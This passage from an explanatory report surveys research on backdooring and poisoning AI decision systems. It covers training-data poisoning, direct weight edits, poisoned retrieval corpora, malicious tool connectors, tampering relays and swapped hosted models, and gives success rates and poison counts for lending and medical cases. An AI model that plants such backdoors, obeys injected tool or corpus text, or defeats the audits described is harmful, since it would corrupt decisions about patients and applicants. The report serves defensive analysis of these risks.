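A buyer who does not know the trigger can measure the model's accuracy on clean inputs but not how often the attack succeeds. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, and 20 of them, from the attacker's accomplices, contain the trigger. A random test of 5,000 applications would include one of these on average, and more than a third of such tests would include none. One extra error would not stand out, because the number of errors in such a test typically varies by about 20 by chance for a model that is right 90% of the time.

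An attack success rate can also overstate the attack's effect. If a model would approve 70% of applicants anyway, a 90% approval rate among triggered applications is an increase of only 20 percentage points. A fair test counts only cases where the right answer differs from the one the attacker wants, as Dong and colleagues did with their factory permits.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

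Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because even a small percentage of their training text is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

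The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

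Gibberish is very different from a subtle change of judgment, because the same crude response suits any prompt and the first person to see it would know that something was wrong. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model any further. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

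How well the gibberish result applies to decisions depends on the attack. "Approve whenever the mark appears" is a simple rule that may be no harder to learn than gibberish, although a language model would also have to produce believable reasons for the approval. A diffuse shift in decisions differs because the clean examples contradict it, and the constant number of poisoned examples that worked for gibberish doesn't indicate how many it would take.

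*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, which makes an AI agent run a malicious command, survives the full sequence of later training, including reinforcement learning for tool use. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived and the model's ordinary performance did not suffer. At 0.0005%, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That lower share was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, in a smaller body of text than that study's 13-billion-parameter model was trained on.

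The weak result comes from a single training run of a four-billion-parameter model. The two studies also planted different behaviours, and only the later one put its models through full agent training, so it is unclear which difference matters most. But it would be wrong to tell a hospital that 250 web pages are enough to control its AI agent. An attacker may still be able to poison 0.1% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset.

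Attackers need far fewer examples to poison fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), they poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or 90 examples in a training set of 24,500. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and close to 0% when it was absent. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes an informal demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, who needed ten examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model write code with a serious security hole. She found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. Attackers have more difficulty getting access at this stage. Anyone can edit a web page, but fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note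 that researchers know less about how feasible it is to infiltrate those contractors.

### Three ways into an agent's training

The most detailed study of where poison can enter is *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which tests three points of compromise for AI agents that use software tools or browse the web. The planted backdoor makes the agent send a user's confidential information to an outside server.

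An attacker can introduce a backdoor into an agent at three points. At the first, the attacker supplies some of the recorded tasks on which a developer fine-tunes the agent. At the second, the attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The third is the websites and tools that a strong "teacher" model uses, because developers often record the teacher's work and train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can plant instructions that the teacher obeys, and the cheaper model learns from the recording, all without the attacker touching the developer's data or model.

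| Point of compromise | Success in tool-use tasks | Success in web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
| Base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Pages or tools where the teacher works | 100% with 200 (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |

The attack's success rate rose abruptly with the number of poisoned examples. In the tool-use tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. A developer who removes half of the poisoned examples may therefore stop the attack or hardly affect it, depending on how many the attacker supplied. Model size mattered only at the low end of the range. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with three billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with seven to 32 billion.

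Task performance did not reveal the poisoning. Agents trained on poisoned data completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, and far more than the base model. In the third scenario, fine-tuning raised the share of completed tool-use tasks from 22.6% to 43.8%, which would have given a developer a good reason to deploy the model.

In the third scenario, the hidden instructions that fooled the teacher also served as the trigger later, so the attack might only reflect agents' known weakness to such instructions. To test this, Boisvert and colleagues showed the instructions to agents that had not trained on the poisoned recordings. Those agents followed them 17% of the time in the tool-use tasks and 41% of the time on the web, compared with 100% and 91.7% after the poisoned training. The training therefore accounted for most of the effect in the tool-use tasks and about half of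 it on the web.

In the persistence tests on base models, the researchers had poisoned half of the training examples for tool use and a quarter of those for the web. A base model's publisher could poison this much data, because it chooses all the training data, but the results provide little evidence about a backdoor that a minor contributor plants with a hundred examples. In a separate test, the researchers took a tool-use model trained on only 5% poisoned data and trained it further by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, with a reward for each completed task. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the reward never penalised the hidden behaviour.

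When the researchers changed the planted behaviour from leaking data to visiting an attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. That failure is visible, whereas an agent can leak data and still finish its task. A planted loan approval would be more like the data theft, because the application would still end with a decision in the usual form.

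### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can change the stored weights doesn't need poisoned data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a study from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered fewer than ten neurons, the network's computing units, to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They chose neurons that contribute almost nothing to the model's normal output, so the edit leaves ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged.

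In an eight-billion-parameter model built for command-line work, edits to seven neurons produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. Fitting the edit took only 23 example tasks. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the same number of examples gave a success rate of 51.0%, and about 2,400 raised it to 83.7%. The edit's success also depends on the format in which the surrounding software expects commands. When the researchers moved an edited model to an agent format they had not used for fitting, it produced the exact planted action 40% of the time.

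According to Zeng and colleagues, the AI coding agent Claude Code discovered the core of the method on its own in February 2026, so attackers may not need deep expertise to find similar ones. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. An attacker would need permission to change the stored weights, which they could gain through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that trains its own models is therefore still vulnerable to its own staff and to anyone who breaks into its storage.

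The number of edited neurons limits the length of the planted output, so a handful could hardly produce a page of false reasoning about a patient. But a short command is enough to take over a machine, because it can fetch a longer program. A decision such as "refuse" can be even shorter, so the limit would not protect a system that acts on a single word of output, although Zeng and colleagues did not test a planted decision.

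Some newer language models also contain a learned memory, a large table from which the model retrieves stored values as it reads. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing only this memory and the parameters that connect it to the rest of the model. They started with a tiny model of 14.2 million parameters that had to choose the correct tool from five. When another tool was correct, the model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger present and 0.1% of the time without it. Its overall accuracy without the trigger was 99.6%.

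In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized open model, the researchers changed 0.019% of the parameters so that the trigger switched off the model's refusal of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 47.8% of requests in one standard set and 64.0% in another. Without the trigger, the model complied with at most 0.9% of the requests in either set. The attack succeeded less often than in the tiny model, which is a reason for caution about results from toy systems, although the planted behaviours differed too. A developer who stores the memory table separately from the main weights, as the inventors of one such design propose, would have to verify both, because checking the main weights alone would not reveal the change.

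### From one base model to many

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a base model for triage notes or credit files, or buy one that a supplier has already adapted. Zeng and colleagues note that the version people download is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy from a public hub. A fault in the base model can pass into many models derived from it, and each person who republishes a copy can add another.

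Whether the fault survives depends partly on what the later training contains. Clean fine-tuning data rarely includes the trigger together with the correct answer, so it doesn't directly train the model out of the planted rule, though it can still weaken the rule by accident. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly eroded the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. According to Microsoft, Anthropic had earlier shown that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. By contrast, ordinary retraining on clean audio nearly removed the fault from Whisper, one of the Imperial College speech models.

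Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted a backdoor with as few as 90 poisoned examples, and it still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A supplier that says it fine-tuned a base model on its own carefully selected data gives the buyer some reassurance, but probably less than the supplier thinks.

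In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of experiments on backdoor survival. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that made it take actions such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting files. They then acted as a defender who doesn't know the trigger. They planted a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to drop it, hoping that the unknown backdoor would disappear as well.

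In 115 experiments, planting the defender's second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. After the defender trained the model to remove the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When there were two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Even where the malicious behaviour had stopped, traces inside the model suggested that it still detected the trigger.

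The 56% is consistent with the survival rates above 90% in *Malice in Agentland*. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, as a customer would, while Huang and colleagues taught the model a new triggered behaviour that competed with the old one. Ordinary adaptation is therefore likely to leave more backdoors in place than this defence does. Neither team tested a model that a bank or hospital had adapted for its own decisions.

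A backdoor also works only if the finished product can carry out the planted behaviour. If a lender adapts a language model so that it outputs only a score between 0 and 100, a backdoor that makes it write a command has no effect, even if the model still recognises the trigger. An attacker who knows the intended use can plan for it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that stays dormant until a customer adapts the model through prompt learning, a method that takes little compute. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it fooled the models close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

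The researchers did not need the customer's data, because similar images were enough. When they guessed the customer's task badly, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was almost useless for its real job, which the customer would have noticed. An attacker who compromises a base model reaches many organisations but knows less about each one's decisions. Someone who wants to change approvals at a particular bank would do better to compromise the company that fine-tunes the bank's model.

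### Commands, stolen data and changed judgments

The high success rates in these experiments are mostly for attacks that make agents run commands or leak data. Few of the experiments measured how often an attack led to a wrong judgment about a case.

| What the planted behaviour did | Experiment | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ran an attacker's command | Zeng and colleagues, smaller model | 98.8% to 99.7% |
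| Ran an attacker's command | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, lowest dose | 1.4% |
| Sent private data to an attacker | Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned pages and tools | 91.7% to 100% |
| Sent a conversation out by email | Microsoft and Science Tokyo, reported by Help Net Security | 75% |
| Stopped refusing harmful requests | Fogel and colleagues, large model | 47.8% and 64.0% |
| Chose the wrong tool | Fogel and colleagues, tiny model | 96.6% |
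| Misclassified an image | BadBone, reported by Help Net Security | About 99% |

Only the last two rows show a changed judgment, one in an artificial task and the other on standard test images. Two older cases are similar. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A lender's model that treated an employer's name as a bad sign would work in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues describe how the company Mithril Security edited a model in 2023 to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard tests. Poisoning studies on medical and financial models are closer still to real decisions.

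The results on commands are good evidence that a trigger can reliably produce one fixed output, which may be all a targeted shift requires. They are weaker evidence of the effect on the final decision, because a malicious command does damage as soon as the agent runs it, while a planted approval still has to pass the lender's fixed rules and perhaps a loan officer's review.

These measurements miss a diffuse shift, because an attack success rate counts only the cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen output. The lender in the earlier example lost 240 good borrowers to a shift of three points in 10,000 scores, and an experimenter who counted only planted commands, leaked files or wrong labels would not have recorded any of it.

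## Compromised retrieval sources, tools and hosted models

A bank that downloads a model's weights can keep the file and retest it at any time, because even a poisoned file stays the same. But a decision system usually also depends on components that can change after the bank has approved them. These include the documents the model looks up, the tools it calls, the service that relays its requests and, if the model runs on someone else's servers, the model itself. An attacker who controls one of these components can wait until the bank has finished testing before changing it.

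### Five passages among millions

A *retrieval corpus* is the set of documents that a system searches at run time for evidence to give a language model. A benefits agency might use one for its rules and guidance, so that the model answers from the current text instead of what it learned in training.

A language model can't read the whole corpus for every question, so a program called a retriever selects a few passages. It converts the question, Q, and each passage, T, into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when the texts are about similar things. It then gives each passage a score,

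S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T compute the embeddings and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. The k passages with the highest scores go to the language model, and the others have no effect on the answer. The score measures similarity of subject, so a false passage can score as high as a true one. If k is five, an attacker who gets five passages to the top for one question controls all the evidence on it, however many genuine passages the corpus contains.

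*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could control a language model's answers by adding texts to the corpus the model retrieves from. The corpus held 2,681,468 passages. The researchers planted five texts for each target question, about 0.0002% of the corpus, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker could not read the corpus or send questions to the retriever or the model, and only needed a way to add texts. If the corpus comes from public web pages, an attacker could add them by editing a page. For an agency's private corpus, the attacker would need an insider or an outside source from which the agency imports documents.

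The models in that experiment are several generations old, and the attacker targeted questions with short factual answers. Whether someone qualifies for housing benefit depends on several facts and rules, so a planted passage may not determine the answer as easily. However, later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one planted passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one passage per question.

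A planted passage also has to compete with genuine ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of the 2024 attack in which success fell as the corpus grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand, and a study in which a planted text's effect depended on the corpus around it. These findings are hard to reconcile with a 97% success rate among millions of passages, unless success depends on how many genuine passages address the same question. In that case, an attacker would do best to target a rare question that the guidance hardly covers.

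In a small corpus, a single passage can be retrieved in most cases. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes an experiment on a collection of policy rules, apparently about 60 of them. When one rule was planted, the system retrieved it for about 85% of prompts. With about five planted rules, it retrieved an average of 2.65 of them per prompt, and adding more made little difference. These figures measure retrieval, not whether the model's answers changed. Still, a planted rule that is slightly too strict about income could shift decisions across most of an agency's cases, without the attacker having to select any of them.

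A person can at least read a planted passage. If the agency logs the passages used in each decision, it can find every case that used a planted one. Without such a log, the agency might find the passage but not know whom it harmed.

### Tools and connectors

A tool lets a model use an outside system, for example to look up an applicant's income in a tax register. The connector between the model and the tool often follows a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and each call returns a value. The model usually has nothing to check the description or the value against, so it treats both as fact.

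An attacker who controls the connector can return a false income for chosen applicants, with the same effect as the false permit dates in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The attacker can also cause a wrong decision while returning only true values. Suppose the tool returns annual income, and the attacker changes its description to say the figure is monthly. The model would multiply a correct £20,000 by twelve, and the agency would refuse the claim. An auditor who compared the returned value with the tax register would find no discrepancy.

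Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 284 attacks on AI agents into eight groups. The largest group, with 70 attacks, targeted tools and the actions they carry out. Across all groups, 33 attacks hid something in a tool's description or input format that took effect when the agent chose or called the tool. A malware scanner would miss such text, as it would miss a backdoor in the weights. Some tools also behaved harmlessly during inspection and changed after deployment. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ from what criminals do. But JFrog's *supply chain attackers are coming for your agents* names postmark-mcp, from September 2025, as the first malicious MCP server in the wild.

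An organisation can monitor its agents for unusual behaviour, but a change of model may make the detector unreliable. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 records of agents at work, half of them with a simulated compromise such as a tool that secretly copies data. Detectors trained on one language model's records were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on others, no better than chance, mainly because models differ in their timing. A detector trained on all six models in the study and given the identity of the model being monitored reached 90.6%, but an organisation can't train a detector in advance on a model that its provider switches to without notice.

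The simulated attacks also stole data, which changes how much information passes through a tool and how long each step takes. A connector that only returns a wrong income figure changes neither, so this kind of detector would probably miss it.

### Relays between the customer and the model

Many organisations reach hosted models through a relay (also called a router), such as LiteLLM, which sits between the customer and the model providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use relays to manage access keys, reduce costs and switch models when one fails. Encryption protects the request on its way to and from the relay, but the relay itself handles plain text, so it can change the instructions, choose another model or rewrite the reply. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider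 uses cryptography to guarantee that the customer receives what the model wrote.

An attacker who controls a relay between a bank and its loan model can read the applicant's name in each request and alter only the replies about his accomplices, so he needs no trigger. The bank's log would contain the altered reply, which would look like a normal one from the model. If the provider keeps a log, it would contain the genuine reply, but nobody ordinarily compares the two logs.

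Some relays tamper with replies. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays, bought through online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code, and two used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Even a benign relay can pass its traffic to a malicious one. The researchers set up poorly secured decoys and received traffic from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of them, the agent could act without asking for approval.

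Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies. They chose services that had public prices and an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal, which may explain part of the difference. Their requests were also harmless and contained no credentials, so they might not have triggered an attack that activates only when it detects something valuable.

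They did find two other problems. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tool use, but none did so in a second round of tests. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the request or counted tokens differently.

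Hidden instructions could greatly affect decisions. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus's score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing to answer. They don't claim that the instruction caused the whole difference. But a relay that added a sentence about caution to every loan application might shift many decisions without replacing the model or rewriting its replies.

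### A different model under the same name

A hosted model can change for ordinary reasons, such as the provider releasing an update or a reseller substituting a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at lower prices or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

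The researchers also compared the replies with the typical output of known models. Of the 24 reseller endpoints they tested, 11 failed this check. They note that a failure supports the suspicion that the model was swapped but doesn't prove it. The resellers' likely motive is money, but a hospital that relied on such an endpoint would still get wrong answers.

A more careful operator would replace only some of the replies. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 25 questions that the official model usually answers correctly and several cheaper models don't. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official model's. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test detected the substitution.

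| Model paid for | Cheaper substitute | 10% of replies replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% |

These rates are optimistic because the researchers had selected the questions using the same substitute answers. When they ran the test on real relays, it flagged seven of the ten cheap ones and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and added instructions or other settings could also have caused the flags.

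The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. Most of the lost flags involved small differences. But one relay that charged the official price had matched the official Astra's accuracy in the first round and was 25 percentage points less accurate in the second. Some of its replies included the claim that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, as an older model's might.

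Smaller changes are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish models from their compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. A statistical comparison of replies also failed when only 20% of the replies came from compressed models. The researchers warn that a dishonest provider could recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

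Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a more sensitive test for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

Honest providers configure the model differently, which can make all their replies somewhat more or less surprising. The test adjusts for this shift, then counts the replies with z above 3. An honest provider should produce only a few. With 200 requests and 10% of replies replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At most 6.9% of audits of any ordinary honest provider raised a false alarm. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test almost never detected it, even when a quarter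 of the replies were replaced. A bank can't use the test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because their weights aren't public.

All these audits are designed to detect a provider that replaces replies more or less at random to save money. If an attacker instead altered the replies for 20 accomplices among a bank's 100,000 applicants, a random sample of 200 real applications would include an accomplice's only about 4% of the time. Even then, one odd reply would not raise an alarm, because the thresholds in Mei and colleagues' tests were between five and eight. If the auditor sent standard test questions instead of real applications, none would come from an accomplice.

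### Harder to remove, easier to investigate

Poisoned weights are in some ways the worst of these compromises because the fault can survive further training and spread to every copy, but they also leave the best evidence.

| Component | How long the change lasts | Whom it can affect | How to undo it | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned weights | Until someone replaces the model, and sometimes through retraining | Everyone who uses the file or a model derived from it | Retrain or replace the model | The file, which the bank can run again |
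| Retrieval corpus | Until someone removes the passage | Everyone who searches the corpus | Delete the passage and its copies | The passage, and a log of which cases used it |
| Tool or connector | Until its operator changes it back | All its users, or selected cases | Disconnect it or restore an older version | Saved descriptions and returned values |
| Relay | As little as one request | Any customer or case the attacker selects | Connect to the provider directly | A genuine reply in the provider's log, if there is one |
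| Hosted model | Until the next replacement | All customers, or selected ones | Ask the provider to restore the old model | The replies, but no copy of the model |

A bank that suspects its downloaded model has been compromised can run every old application through both that model and a clean one, and compare the decisions. It can't do this with a hosted model that the provider has since replaced. It can run the old applications through the replacement, but different decisions might only reflect ordinary differences between the two models.

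Switching to another relay takes far less work than retraining a model. The attacker can also undo the attack easily, restoring normal service before anyone investigates. The bank would then have a few altered replies among thousands of genuine ones, and testing the relay would reveal no fault.

### What an approval covers

Suppose the bank tests and approves its loan system in March. It can record a digital fingerprint of any weights it holds, save a copy of the retrieval corpus and store the text of every tool description. If one of these changes, the bank will know that the March tests no longer apply and can repeat the ones the change affects.

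For a hosted model, the bank may be able to record little more than a name, which is supplied by whoever sends the reply. One relay in the study by Wu and colleagues returned a dated version name for Astra in 101 of 185 replies and an undated one in the rest. Hardware that produces evidence of which software is running could help. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes this for relays, but it requires the operator's cooperation. Without such evidence, a pass on the tests in March gives the bank little information about which model scored an application in June.

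## Decisions in health care

A hospital may use several AI components in one day to care for a patient with a bad cough. One ranks the people in the waiting room by urgency, and another checks the X-ray for pneumonia. An AI scribe turns the doctor's conversation with the patient into a note for the medical record. A language model may read that note and suggest a diagnosis or a drug. If the patient needs an intensive-care bed or a donor organ, a model may help rank the candidates.

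One component's output can also become another's training data. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that an AI scribe's notes enter the health record, on which hospitals later train other models. A false statement in a note can therefore affect the patient's own treatment and, a year or two later, the treatment of other doctors' patients.

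Some of the components come from specialist medical companies and others from the large cloud providers. A hospital that builds its own model usually still starts from someone else's pretrained model and uses open-source frameworks. Abtahi and colleagues think in-house development may increase some risks, because a hospital has fewer security specialists than a large AI company. The evidence comes from experiments, because no attack on any of these components has been confirmed.

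### False facts in the training text

Most of the poisoning experiments described so far used a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead planted ordinary medical misinformation, which can affect anyone who asks about the subject, in The Pile, an open training dataset that includes medical papers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 false articles, and the team had generated 150,000 such articles within a day. TechSpot reports that with this amount of misinformation, over 7% of the answers contained wrong information, and that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

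The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing two models by these scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean one. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes from this study that benchmark performance cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

The poisoned text made up 0.001% of the total. Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. They keep the poisoned share the same, which assumes that the number of false articles has to grow with the training data. Souly and colleagues' backdoor did not need more documents in larger training sets, but in Alber and colleagues' attack, genuine articles about vaccines contradict the false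 ones.

If genuine text dilutes misinformation, rare subjects are the easiest to poison. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. Someone trying to promote one drug would therefore have less genuine text to outweigh than someone trying to change the general advice on blood pressure.

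Alber and colleagues also built a defence, which compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful content that a check catches (recall) with the share of its warnings that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

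The implied precision is about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. That share would be higher in a hospital where harmful statements were rarer than in the test.

An attacker can also plant a false claim in a finished model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found that the claim also affects the model's answers to related questions. The preprint, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), describes tests on GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, using 8,794 prompts on 884 biomedical topics. In one example, the attacker wants the model to say that insulin treats low blood sugar. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a patient given it on that advice could die.

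### A model that predicts death

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted a backdoor in four language models that use doctors' and nurses' notes to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They trained the models on 14,068 hospital visits from MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records, and tested them on another 3,107. They altered the training procedure as well as the data, so an attacker using this method would have to control the supplier's training, not just contribute a few notes.

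The models gave the attacker's chosen prediction 88% to 91% of the time when the notes contained the trigger, and otherwise performed about as well as clean models. Lyu and colleagues measured this performance with the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The AUC fell by 0.01 or stayed the same in three of the four models and rose from 0.83 to 0.86 in the fourth.

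They also tested one model in both directions. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time both when it changed death to survival and when it changed survival to death, but the second result is much better evidence that the attack works. Only 359 of the 3,107 test patients died, so a model that always predicts survival would be right 88.4% of the time. In the first test, the backdoored model was right about 89.5% of clean cases. A model could reach that accuracy while missing nine deaths in ten without any trigger, in which case the attack would have added almost nothing. In the second test, the clean accuracy was 89.1%, so without the trigger the model wrongly predicted death for at most about one survivor in eight. Only the trigger can explain the rise in those wrong predictions to 90.3%.

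A false prediction of survival could delay urgent care for a patient who needs it, and a false prediction of death might make doctors less willing to try a demanding treatment. Doctors at the bedside have other information, but trials in which clinicians received wrong advice suggest that this information would prevent only some of these errors.

### Errors within the range of medical opinion

A model that knows a lot of medicine may ignore a plainly false planted passage. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this by planting errors that a competent doctor might make.

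Researchers attacked systems that look up an earlier image similar to the new patient's and give its report to a language model as evidence. Some planted reports made a finding sound milder or more serious than it was. Others replaced the diagnosis with a disease that looks similar on a scan, or changed the recommendation, for example from an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months. The researchers also slightly altered the accompanying images so that the system would retrieve them for many patients. The attacker did not need to know who the patients would be, but did need a sample of images like those in the collection the system searches.

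The planted entries made up less than 1% of each corpus. Across five models, including GPT-5, and five sets of chest X-rays and tissue images, performance fell by 8.78% on average. It fell much further when the system retrieved a planted entry. The following scores are for GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Evidence available to GPT-5 | Score |
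|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 81.2 |
| No corpus | 74.7 |
| Poisoned corpus, all questions | 70.3 or 72.3, depending on the retriever |
| Poisoned corpus, only questions where a planted entry was retrieved | 44.4 |

In this test, a hospital would have done better with no corpus than with a poisoned one. The questions in the last row may have been harder to begin with, so the attack may not account for the whole drop.

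Filters for unusual images, unusual text or mismatches between the two had little effect on how often the system retrieved planted entries. The knowledge-graph check would probably not help much either, because a graph can record that antibiotics do not cure viral infections but not how severe a particular patient's pneumonia is.

Such errors may never clearly break the hospital's policy, just as biasing decisions on borderline loan applications may never clearly break a lender's. Yang and colleagues planted errors in both directions and measured the loss of accuracy, so their figures don't show how far a one-sided attack could move a hospital's decisions.

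### Steering distressed patients towards a drug

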